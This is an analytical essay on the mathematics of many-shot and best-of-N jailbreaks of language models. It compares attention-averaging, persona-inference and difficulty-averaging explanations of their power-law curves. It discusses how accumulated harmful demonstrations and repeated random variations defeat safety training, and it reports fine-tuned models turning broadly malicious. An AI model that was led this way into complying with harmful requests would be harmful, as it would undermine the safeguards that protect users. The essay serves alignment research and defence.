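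Refusals are harder to explain with equal weighting. Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. This roughly fits an equal average, in which the refusals would have about 9% of the weight. But Chen and colleagues report that a single refusal placed after the final question sharply reduces the success of many-shot attacks, even though it would have only about 1% of the weight in an equal average with a hundred harmful demonstrations. They attribute its strength to safety training, which they think makes the model respond much more to a refusal than to a harmful answer. The refusal's position may also matter, and the toy model doesn't include position.

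The toy model also predicts an exponent of 1, but the Claude 2.0 plots suggested exponents below 0.1 for malicious requests and above 1 for personality questions.

The start token could explain the low values. On log-log axes, the curve r/(r + n) falls with a slope of n/(r + n), which stays small until the demonstrations receive a substantial share of the attention. With r = 157 and a floor of zero, the NLL would fall by about 29% between 1 and 64 demonstrations, a drop equal to the full height of the plot for malicious requests. But unlike the fitted power law, this curve gets steeper as n grows.

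Values above 1 are harder to explain. If the NLL falls in proportion to the distance from m, no choice of r makes the slope exceed 1. A more complicated relation between the head's output and the NLL could make the curve steeper for a while, but then that relation, rather than the averaging, would explain the curve's shape.

Even a perfect fit would not show what the averaged vectors encode. The derivation would be the same whether each v_i encoded "this question received a full answer", which would be task learning, or "this speaker is callous".

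Bigelow and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They pushed a model towards a persona by adding a vector to its activations, and they argue that both this and demonstrations change how much probability the model assigns to that persona. If they are right, a vector can carry this kind of information.

The formula with the start token matches a standard Bayesian estimate. Suppose someone judging how callous a speaker is starts with a guess, v_start, which they trust as much as r observations, and then makes n observations whose average is m. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, their new estimate is (r v_start + n m) / (r + n), which is also the attention head's output. A head that averaged evidence about a persona would therefore produce the same curve as one that averaged information about a task.

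### Why one mechanism could have many exponents

The exponents don't match, but defenders of a shared mechanism reasonably reply that a single way of learning can produce many different exponents.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, give the clearest example. They studied a very simple method for predicting a chaotic system, such as a model of the weather. The method searches the system's past record for the stretch most similar to the latest one and copies what came next. They ran it on 135 systems. The error fell as a power law in the length of the record, and the exponent varied from system to system.

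The explanation is geometric. The states that a chaotic system visits form a shape with some dimension d, which need not be a whole number. In a record of length L, the number of past states within a small distance e of the present one is proportional to L e^d. The closest match lies roughly where this number reaches 1, so its distance is proportional to L^(-1/d). The error is proportional to that distance, so the exponent is 1/d. Halving the error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and eight times in three. The measured exponents followed this rule fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

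Work on other kinds of learning supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) reports exponents of 0.98 for learning linear rules from context, 0.51 for linear rules in which only a few inputs matter, and 0.43 for decision trees. The toy model's exponent of 1 fits only the first of these tasks.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) includes a case that shows how a very small exponent could arise, though it covers training examples rather than demonstrations in a prompt. In this case, the k-th most common kind of situation has a frequency proportional to k^(-(1+b)), and a learner masters each kind after meeting it once. After n examples, the learner has typically met the kinds with a frequency above about 1/n, of which there are around n^(1/(1+b)). The share of situations it still gets wrong is the total frequency of all the rarer kinds,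 which is proportional to n^(-b/(1+b)). When b is smaller, rare kinds make up more of the total and the error falls more slowly. The exponent is 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.09 for b = 0.1.

So defenders can say that the network has one general procedure for extracting whatever a set of demonstrations has in common. On this account, harmful and benign curves have the same form because both come from this procedure, and their exponents differ because some things are harder to learn than others. Inferring a persona would then be one use of the procedure rather than an alternative to it. This is the most plausible version of the view, and it fits the measurements better than the toy model does.

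If the theory is compatible with any exponent, the only evidence left for it is that both curves follow a power law. Other processes, including counting and copying, also produce power laws. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces another power law to averaging over easy and hard problems.

The reply also weakens the claim about defences. If harmful and benign learning share only the step that gathers information, a defence doesn't have to change that step. In the toy model, a developer could keep the averaging and change f, the step that turns the average into an answer, only for harmful requests. The added refusal that Chen and colleagues tested may do something similar. They report that it preserved performance on general and long-document benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't measure how much a model gains from hundreds of benign demonstrations.

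## The view that the model infers a compliant persona

On the persona view, the network learns from the demonstrations who is speaking. The averaging account describes how a network might combine demonstrations, but not what it learns from them.

Marks and colleagues set out this view most fully. In their account, a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker starts with several hypotheses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative, each with a different probability. Training the model to refuse a harmful request makes the hypotheses on which the Assistant would refuse more likely and the others less likely. The others remain possible, so text in the prompt can make them likely again. They explain many-shot jailbreaks as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

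Much of the support for this view comes from fine-tuning. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states unless the model has inferred something about the speaker. The range of characters a model can adopt also seems to form early and survive safety training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22% of pretraining, and later training did not erase them.

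The view does not explain some attacks well. Researchers can search for gibberish strings that make a model comply, and Marks and colleagues doubt that any model infers a more compliant Assistant from such a string. They suggest that the string disrupts the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as drunkenness might disrupt an author's portrayal of a character. The random filler text that Kim and colleagues used in long prompts is similarly hard for the view to explain. The disruption explanation is reasonable, but it means that a successful attack is not in itself evidence of persona inference.

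### Demonstrations as evidence

The mathematics behind the view comes from work on harmless tasks. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that each training document has a topic and a form that persist from sentence to sentence. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer this topic and form, which make up the document's hidden "concept".

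Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model weighs the concepts that could have produced this text, finds that the biography pattern fits best and answers "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

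Xie and colleagues proved that a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly will infer the right concept as examples accumulate, provided each example's evidence for that concept outweighs the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. In-context learning also appeared in small networks they trained on artificial documents, and it depended on those documents having hidden concepts.

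A concept in this theory can be a task or a speaker. Nothing in the proof depends on which.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to safety training. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight p and a well-behaved component with weight 1 - p. Safety training makes p small. If each new sentence from the ill-behaved component favours it over the other by at least d on average, in units of log odds, then some prompt of

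(log(1/p) + log(1/t) + log 4) / d

sentences brings the whole model's behaviour to within t of the ill-behaved component's. With d = 1 and t = 0.01, this is 20 sentences when p is one in a million. Making p another million times smaller adds only 14 sentences. Safety training that leaves any trace of a behaviour therefore delays the attacker without stopping them.

The result, often summarised as showing that prompts can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of, depends on two strong conditions. The ill-behaved part of the mixture must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and new sentences must keep separating the two parts however long the prompt becomes. The mixture itself is not a strong condition, since any probability distribution can be written as a mixture of a worse part and a better part. Xhonneux found that more demonstrations stopped helping in Llama models, which suggests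 that real demonstrations don't always meet the two strong conditions.

Wolf and colleagues also considered a conversation in which the model writes its own replies. Each refusal is then evidence for the well-behaved component, and the attacker needs extra text to outweigh it. A many-shot prompt doesn't need this extra text because the attacker also writes the assistant's replies.

### Two personas, step by step

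The simplest version of the view has two hypotheses about the assistant. One persona complies with harmful requests and the other refuses them. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that demonstration under the compliant persona divided by its probability under the refusing one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

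log odds = log prior odds + n w

Here w is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, or the evidence per shot. It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Suppose that the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 in favour of refusal and that each shot is worth 0.5 nats, so that it multiplies the odds by 1.65. The log odds start at -6.9 and reach zero after 6.9/0.5 = 13.8 demonstrations, where the two personas are equally likely. If the compliant persona always gives the harmful answer and the refusing one never does, the probability of that answer is odds/(1 + odds), and

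NLL = log(1 + 1/odds) = log(1 + 1,000 e^(-0.5n))

| Demonstrations (n) | Success rate | NLL | Slope since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 | |
| 1 | 0.16% | 6.41 | |
| 2 | 0.27% | 5.91 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.73% | 4.92 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 5.2% | 2.96 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 75% | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 99.99% | 0.0001 | 11 |

The last column gives the steepness of the curve on log-log axes. A power law with K = 0 would have the same steepness in every row, but here it rises from 0.12 to 11. Well before the midpoint, the NLL is close to 6.9 - 0.5n, which is a straight line on ordinary axes. Well after it, the NLL is close to 1,000 e^(-0.5n), so each added demonstration cuts it by 39%.

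The simplest persona model therefore does not predict the curve that Anil and colleagues measured. The theories above have the same problem. In Xie and colleagues' proof, the weight of each wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Wolf and colleagues' upper limit on the gap between a prompted model and its ill-behaved component has the same form as the NLL here, with log(1/p) in place of 6.9 and d in place of 0.5.

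Assuming that the compliant persona sometimes refuses doesn't turn the predicted curve into a power law. If the persona gives the harmful answer 90% of the time, the NLL levels off at 0.105, but the curve still steepens as it falls. Averaging over many questions or hypotheses, each with its own exponential, can bring the curve much closer to a power law. But this effect comes from the averaging and would apply equally to a mixture of tasks.

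The two-persona model better explains another finding by Anil and colleagues, that safety training raised the intercept and left the slope almost unchanged. Suppose safety training makes the compliant persona another thousand times less likely, so the prior odds become 1 to 1,000,000. Once the harmful answer is likely, this multiplies the NLL by 1,000 at every n, which moves the curve straight up on log-log axes without changing its slope at any n. But while the harmful answer is still unlikely, lower prior odds also make the curve flatter. So the model predicts parallel curves only where the attack is already succeeding.

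### How much a demonstration should count

The example with 0.5 nats assumes that the refusing persona never complies, so a single demonstration would rule that persona out if the model took it at face value. Even if the refusing persona complied one time in a thousand, the first demonstration would multiply the odds by 1,000 and make the two personas equally likely, and a second would make the compliant one almost certain. But Claude 2.0 needed far more than two demonstrations before it answered most harmful requests.

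The persona view needs to explain why the model learns so slowly. The model may give little weight to the demonstrations because the user could have made up the conversation, which would make the assistant's lines weak evidence about the real Assistant. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory, and the evidence per shot still has to be estimated from the curve because the theory doesn't predict it.

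Wolf and colleagues tried to measure the evidence independently. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 (13B) to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. Its sentences differed from those of the ordinary chat model by about 20 nats each. When they put such sentences into the chat model's prompt, it became disagreeable after about three, close to their estimate from how fast the two models' predictions converged. So a persona can take over quickly when the evidence is strong. But the 20 nats cover every difference between the two models' sentences, including wording and format, and only part of that may concern the speaker's character.

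The same test suggested that the evidence per sentence was about five times weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Wolf and colleagues cautiously propose that safety training makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to recognise. In the two-persona model, easier recognition would mean a larger w and a steeper curve. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant slope that Anil and colleagues reported.

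### Evidence that grows more slowly than the prompt

Bigelow and colleagues keep the two hypotheses but let the evidence accumulate more slowly. In place of n w they write

log odds = b + gamma N^(1-alpha)

where N is the number of demonstrations, b is the log prior odds, and gamma and alpha are constants to fit. If alpha is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the example above. If alpha is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many demonstrations.

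They derive this formula in two steps. First, they count how many answers in the prompt disagree with each hypothesis. Every answer agrees with the target persona and disagrees with its opposite, so the evidence grows in proportion to N. Second, they multiply this evidence by a discount proportional to N^(-alpha). To get the discount, they assume that the NLL of the Nth answer falls as A N^(-alpha), apart from a floor, and sum this over all N answers. The sum is roughly A N^(1-alpha) / (1 - alpha), which gives the formula with gamma = A / (1 - alpha).

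They justify that assumption by citing the power laws that Anil and colleagues, among others, had observed. The discount therefore doesn't follow from persona inference, and a good fit can't show that the persona view explains the power law.

The formula doesn't reproduce the power law either. This example again uses prior odds of 1 to 1,000, with alpha set to 0.5 and gamma chosen so that the two hypotheses are equally likely at 16 demonstrations. The table compares the resulting NLL with a power law with the same alpha and starting point.

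| Demonstrations | NLL from the belief formula | Power law with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.65 |

The discount slows the final collapse of the NLL but doesn't prevent it. Past the midpoint of the S-curve, the NLL shrinks roughly as e^(-gamma N^(1-alpha)), which is faster than any power of N. Bigelow and colleagues therefore use a power law for the NLL in their derivation but arrive at a different curve.

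Some discount may be justified because similar demonstrations partly repeat one another, so the hundredth should add less evidence than the first. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies the same log-odds reasoning to models that also read images, and subtracts a penalty for each pair of similar demonstrations. But someone learning a rule from repetitive examples would discount them in the same way.

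### Adding demonstrations and steering together

The formula describes the model's behaviour well. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, with 100 random prompts at each length. They combined these prompts with steering, which adds a persona vector to the model's activations.

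Each vector was the difference between the average activations for answers that matched the persona and for answers that didn't. They added it at one layer, multiplied by a strength m. A negative m pushes away from the persona. Their full formula is

log odds = a m + b + gamma N^(1-alpha)

where a is a fourth constant to fit. Steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the prior, while demonstrations supply evidence.

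In the square-root example, the model reaches even odds at 16 demonstrations. Steering that raises the prior odds tenfold, to 1 in 100, brings this down to 7. Steering that lowers them tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, pushes it up to 28. A small change in steering can therefore produce a large change in behaviour when the prompt length is near the crossover, and hardly any change elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern. Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover in general:

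N* = (-(a m + b) / gamma)^(1 / (1-alpha))

The correlations below compare predicted with observed results that Bigelow and colleagues had left out of the fit.

| Test | Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five personas | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Five personas | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Five personas | Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
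| Personas | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | |
| Traits the model already favours | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | |
| Sentiment with permuted labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | |

The larger Llama model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, and the formula still fitted. It captures an impressive amount of behaviour with four constants per model and dataset. It also predicts that steering has an additive effect, which would be wrong if, for instance, steering mattered only in short prompts.

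The additive effect has limits. Very strong steering pushes the answers towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues restricted their persona analysis to moderate strengths, up to 3 in either direction for the three darker traits and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The figure of 0.98 comes from testing whether the formula could fill in missing steering strengths, not whether it could predict longer prompts from shorter ones. Each fit uses 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. In each round of testing, Bigelow and colleagues left out a few neighbouring strengths but kept every prompt length.

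A correlation between predicted and actual probabilities also provides little information about the NLL once the model nearly always gives the persona's answer. Predicting 99.9% when the actual probability is 99.999% hardly affects the correlation, but the NLLs differ a hundredfold. The belief formula and a power law disagree most in this region. The results strongly support an S-curve whose midpoint moves with steering, but they provide little evidence about what happens to the NLL after the midpoint.

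### A persona or a labelling rule

In their most revealing test, which did not involve personas, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news labeled positive, neutral or negative, with the labels rotated so that none kept its usual meaning. The model had to learn the new mapping from the demonstrations. It needed many more demonstrations than it had for the personas, but the same formula fitted the results, with a correlation of 0.96. They also steered the model on this task, using a vector that separated the rotated labels from the normal ones.

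Defenders of a unified theory can take this as support. If both kinds of learning are Bayesian inference over hidden concepts, then personas and labelling rules are both kinds of concept. Bigelow and colleagues frame their theory in terms of concepts for this reason. The theory would also explain, without reducing personas to tasks, why harmful and benign curves resemble each other.

But the formula contains nothing specific to a persona. Its evidence term only counts how many answers agree or disagree with a hypothesis, a method Bigelow and colleagues took from earlier research on how people learn rule-based categories. A "narcissist" enters the calculation only as a list of expected answers, just as the rotated labels do. We should expect a good fit in both cases whether the model infers a character, learns a mapping, or does each in a different way.

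Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) give a concrete example of the last possibility in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, such as rolls of differently weighted dice, and found that the networks used context in two ways. For a task that was common in training, the network's activations moved towards a stored vector for that task as the task's Bayesian probability rose. For a new task, the network recorded statistics of the context in a nearly separate set of directions. Removing the directions for new tasks erased at least 85% of the benefit of context on those tasks and at most 4% on the familiar ones.

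Yan and colleagues then studied personas in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt listed statements by one of three personas and asked for another statement by the same persona. They described the model's activations as a weighted mix of the three persona vectors, and the weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This resembles selecting a known speaker, but the method allowed only three candidates, and none of them started with the very low prior that safety training gives a compliant persona.

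In most of the pretrained models that Yan and colleagues tested, the activations on ordinary word tasks, such as translation, also moved towards a known task's vector. When they distorted the tasks in unnatural ways, the activations stayed largely outside the space that those vectors span. They didn't test rotated sentiment labels, but these look more like a distorted task than a familiar one. If the model processes them that way, the same formula fits two processes that use different directions inside the network.

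The sentiment result is better evidence that the formula can't be used to distinguish personas from tasks than that personas and tasks are the same. The broader Bayesian theory may still be right, but once it covers both, calling what the model infers a "persona" doesn't help explain the shape of the curve.

### A compliant speaker or a malicious one

The persona view can add predictions about behaviour outside the demonstrations, depending on which persona the model infers. Marks and colleagues' explanation of many-shot jailbreaks requires only an Assistant that complies with all requests. In practice, that hypothesis is almost the same as the rule "answer every question in full", so it predicts little that task learning doesn't. If the model inferred a malicious Assistant, the persona view would also predict bad advice to someone who asked for help in good faith.

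Marks and colleagues discuss models that became broadly hostile after being fine-tuned to write insecure code for unsuspecting users. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Doing what a user asks is not a sign of malice, which suggests that demonstrations of answering harmful requests should mainly make a model more obedient, while demonstrations of insulting people who asked about cooking should make it nastier, because nobody asked for the insults.

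Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation of fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, and provide some evidence on how far malice spreads. After training on bad examples, their models tended to answer more maliciously when a prompt's activations were closer to those of the examples. The correlation between malice and distance averaged -0.75 across four models. If training had changed the models' whole character, malice should not fall with distance like this.

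For comparison, Li and colleagues put eight malicious answers in the original models' prompts instead. The models then gave some malicious replies to unrelated questions from ordinary users, and the replies did not become milder with distance (the average correlation was +0.43). Li and colleagues take this as evidence of a general persona. If they are right, demonstrations may change the model's persona even where fine-tuning does not.

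This comparison can't distinguish a persona from a narrow habit, though, because Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code they had used for fine-tuning, and the eight demonstrations answered quite different questions. Telling the two apart would require measuring distance from the demonstrations themselves.

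## The view that the shape of the curve reveals little about its cause

The toy averaging model fixes the exponent at 1 and the two-persona model gives an exponential, so neither predicts the measured curve well. The power law may come from averaging the data rather than from the way the language model learns. Every point that Anil and colleagues plot is an average over many questions, and an average can follow a power law even if no single question's curve does.

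### How averaging makes a power law

Suppose an easy question and a hard one both start with an NLL of 1. The easy question's NLL halves with every demonstration, and the hard one's halves every 100 demonstrations. After ten demonstrations they are 0.001 and 0.93, and their average is 0.47. The easy question's NLL is now so close to zero that the average falls at about the slow rate of the hard one. With many questions of graded difficulty, each question's NLL keeps falling at its own constant proportional rate, but the average falls more and more slowly because the slow questions make up a growing share of it.

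To turn this into a formula, suppose that a question's NLL after n demonstrations is e^(-rn), where each question has its own rate r. Suppose also that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. It has two constants, a shape k and a rate constant b, and its density is

p(r) = b^k r^(k-1) e^(-br) / Γ(k)

where Γ(k) is a number that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is k/b. The average NLL is the integral of e^(-rn) p(r) over all r. The two exponentials combine into e^(-(b+n)r), and the integral of r^(k-1) e^(-(b+n)r) is Γ(k) / (b+n)^k. The Γ(k) cancels, which leaves

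average NLL = b^k / (b+n)^k = (1 + n/b)^(-k)

When n is much larger than b, the average is close to b^k n^(-k), a power law with exponent k. The table uses k = 1 and b = 8, and compares the average with a single exponential at the mean rate of 1/8.

| Demonstrations (n) | Average over varied rates | Effect of one more demonstration on the average | Single exponential at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
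| 8 | 0.5 | -5.9% | 0.37 |
| 56 | 0.125 | -1.5% | 0.0009 |
| 248 | 0.031 | -0.4% | 0.00000000000003 |

One more demonstration always cuts the single exponential by 11.8%.

The average has the same form as the formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to their psychopathy curves, although they did not derive it from a mixture. They call it a "bounded power law":

NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-alpha) + K

The average above is the case where n_c = b, alpha = k and K = 0, with C as the starting height. They acknowledge that the bounded version may fit better only because it has an extra constant.

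### Persona inference with varied questions

In the two-persona model, a question's NLL falls exponentially once compliance is likely, at a rate equal to the evidence per shot. If that rate roughly follows a gamma distribution across questions, the average NLL follows the bounded power law. Persona inference can therefore produce the reported curve. Task learning can too, if the model rules out wrong tasks exponentially, and faster for some questions than for others.

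Variation has this effect only if the rate of decay differs from question to question and stays different throughout the prompt. If the questions differ only in their prior odds, then after many shots each NLL is a different constant times the same e^(-wn), where w is the evidence per shot, and the average is still an exponential. The average is also an exponential if the demonstrations differ but each is an independent draw, because each added shot then multiplies the NLL, averaged over random prompts, by the same factor.

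That is awkward for the strictest version of the persona view. The speaker's identity doesn't depend on the final question, so evidence about the speaker should build up at the same rate for every test question. A looser version avoids the problem by allowing many personas. One speaker might admit to feeling no remorse and still disagree with a statement in favour of cruelty, so a demonstration about remorse would count for more on some test questions than on others. This is plausible, but it makes the persona view more like learning question by question which answers to give.

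The average still follows a power law in the long run under the discount that Bigelow and colleagues apply to later evidence. If the evidence grows with the square root of n, the square root of n replaces n in the derivation, and the exponent is k/2.

The derivation also depends on several assumptions:

- Compliance must already be likely. The psychopathy tests get that far, but for the malicious requests, where the NLL mostly reflects the wording of long answers, the derivation has nothing to offer.
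- A question's starting height must be unrelated to its rate. If the slowest questions also start highest, the curve changes.
- The floor K must be zero.
- Some questions must respond very slowly. If every rate were at least 0.05, the average would fall by about 5% or more with each demonstration, which is too fast for a power law in the long run.

In a finite set of questions, one decays most slowly, so the average must eventually become an exponential. This hardly matters for prompts of a few hundred demonstrations. Anil and colleagues used 2,000 questions per personality trait. With k = 1 and b = 8, the slowest of 2,000 would typically have a rate of about 1/16,000, and it would dominate the average only after on the order of 16,000 demonstrations.

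The derivation lacks direct evidence that individual questions behave this way. The published curves are averages, which can't show whether the individual curves are exponential.

### Power laws in repeated attempts

Researchers have looked at the individual curves for a different kind of jailbreak, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone submits many random variations of one harmful request and needs the model to answer only one of them. N is the number of attempts, not demonstrations. The attempts are independent, so the model cannot learn from earlier ones. Even so, earlier work had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in N.

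*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, explains why this is puzzling. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1-p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. They found this exponential decline for individual requests in a set of 159 harmful requests, using several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. They also found it for individual problems in a set of 128 mathematics problems, using Pythia, a family of open models. In both cases, the average over the whole set followed a power law for most models.

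The difference comes from the spread of p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N+1), or 1% after 99 attempts. If p were 0.5 for every request, the failure rate after 99 attempts would be about 1 in 10^30. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent k exactly when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(k-1). The gamma distribution has the same form near zero, so the derivation for demonstrations depends on how common very hard cases are, and the rates don't have to be exactly gamma-distributed.

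Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its curve fell faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no tail of very hard requests. The explanation is more convincing because it accounts for this exception as well as the power laws. The exception also counts against the claim that almost any average produces a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often have the spread of difficulty that produces a power law because designers deliberately include a range of difficulties, and because researchers are more likely to pursue and publish a pattern as interesting as a power law. Both explanations could apply to many-shot jailbreaking. If so, a list of tasks that show power laws would make them look more common than they are.

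The comparison is limited because independence guarantees an exponential for each request in best-of-N jailbreaking, but nothing similar guarantees one for each question in a many-shot prompt. The measures also differ, since the best-of-N researchers average the success rates and then take the logarithm, while Anil and colleagues take the logarithm for each answer and then average. The results are close when nearly every answer is harmful, but a single answer with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the sum of NLLs while hardly changing an average success rate.

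Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the best-of-N curve is a power law. The paper uses a "trap model" from physics, in which a particle escapes by crossing barriers of random height. Each request has a fixed barrier, and each variation of the request adds a random one. Averaged over variations, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(-E), where the effective barrier E is roughly normally distributed across requests. Very small success probabilities are then rarer than any power law requires, so the curve's exponent keeps growing with N.

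Biroli found that the exponent for the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. In tests on two small Qwen models, Biroli fitted the trap model to at most 100 attempts and used it to predict the failure rate for up to 10,000. The predictions were off by a factor of 1.2 or less, compared with factors of 1.4 to 20 for a power law.

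At high numbers of attempts, the measured curve became exponential, which Biroli attributes to the finite set of 400 requests. Once nearly all of them have succeeded, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve. This change began somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts with a lenient automated judge, and beyond 10,000 with a stricter one. The lenient judge is a weak basis for conclusions about harm, since a human check of one model's replies agreed with only 14% of its positive verdicts, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. The drift in the exponent appeared with both judges.

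Biroli and Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the curve's shape comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty, but they disagree about how many requests are very hard. Over a short range, either distribution of difficulty can produce a nearly straight line on log-log axes.

### The power law of practice

Psychologists had a similar argument about human learning. People get faster at a task with practice, but the gains shrink. Researchers had described this as a power law since the 1920s, with the time per trial proportional to a negative power of the number of trials. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom fitted it to so many skills that they proposed treating it as a psychological law. Such a broad regularity suggested a common mechanism, much as the curves for harmful and benign tasks do now.

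Most of those curves were averages over people. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort analysed each person's data separately, using 40 data sets that covered 475 people in 24 experiments. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an exponential described the learning better in more than 80% of individual cases, and averaging had biased the results towards a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) describes the early support for the power law as an artifact of averaging over participants.

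Forgetting shows the same effect. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports an experiment on the sense of balance in which a power function fitted to each individual's data had, on average, a 31% larger error than an exponential. When the researchers pooled all 921 measurements and fitted one curve, the difference was negligible, so the pooled data could not distinguish the two functions.

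Anderson (1999) also lists the objection that most people who fitted power functions left out the constant that the curve approaches in the long run. Exponentials may fit better when that constant is included. The constant plays the same role as K in the formula for many-shot jailbreaking.

In a clear majority of the tasks that *Refining the Law of Practice* covers, a delayed exponential described the individual curves best, rather than a simple one. In a delayed exponential, learning starts slowly before it settles into a steady exponential. The two-persona NLL has a similar form. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 people's curves, each with 500 measurements, and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted better than a single one, often with a brief drop in performance at the join. Averaging can therefore hide structure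 in individual curves, but those curves don't have to be exponentials.

Averaging can also happen within one person. If a memory consists of several traces that decay exponentially at different speeds, that person's forgetting may follow a power law even without pooling data across people. A language model could similarly average over many hypotheses about a single question. So even a power law for one question wouldn't rule out that the underlying learning is exponential.

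S-shaped success rates raise the same difficulty. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, consider memories whose strengths are normally distributed and all decline at the same constant rate. If a person can recall a memory only while its strength is above some threshold, the share recalled falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though each memory weakens steadily. Similarly, if each test question flipped abruptly from refusal to compliance at its own number of demonstrations, the average success rate could still be a smooth S-curve. The S-curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted describe average behaviour well, but they don't establish that belief changes gradually on each question.

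### What the parameters can still reveal

Defenders of the curve-based evidence reasonably reply that a curve's parameters can be informative even if its shape has many possible causes. For example, human heights and measurement errors both follow bell curves for unrelated reasons, but a change in average height is still worth explaining.

In the best-of-N work, for example, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the spread of single-attempt success rates and used it to predict the exponent. Their prediction agreed closely with a direct fit to the curve. The exponent in that setting measures how the hardest requests are distributed, but the researchers could interpret it only because they already knew what process produced the curve.

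Researchers can also rule out explanations by checking how the parameters respond to an intervention. Safety training raised the intercept in the 2024 experiments, and one mundane explanation was that reinforcement learning had changed the model's effective temperature, meaning how strongly it concentrates probability on the most likely words. Anil and colleagues tested this by rescaling the temperature of Claude 2.0 on the insult questions. The best setting lowered the curve by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so temperature can't be the main reason.

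The exponent is harder to interpret. Anil and colleagues treat it as the speed of in-context learning, so they take a constant exponent to mean that safety training does not change that speed. Under the mixture, the exponent k depends on the share of very slow questions, while a uniform change in speed changes b. The table starts from k = 1 and b = 8 and compares two changes that safety training might make.

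| Demonstrations (n) | Original | Every NLL doubled | Every rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 56 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 248 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.061 |

Doubling every NLL corresponds to halving the prior odds of the compliant persona. Halving every rate means the model learns half as fast from each demonstration. By 248 demonstrations, both changes have raised the curve by nearly the same amount and left its slope almost unchanged. Their effects differ clearly only at small n, where the derivation is least reliable.

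The same problem arises without mixtures. In any power law with K = 0, doubling the number of demonstrations needed to reach every level multiplies C by 2^alpha and leaves alpha unchanged. A constant slope is therefore compatible with safety training that makes the model less willing at the outset, slower to learn from demonstrations, or both.

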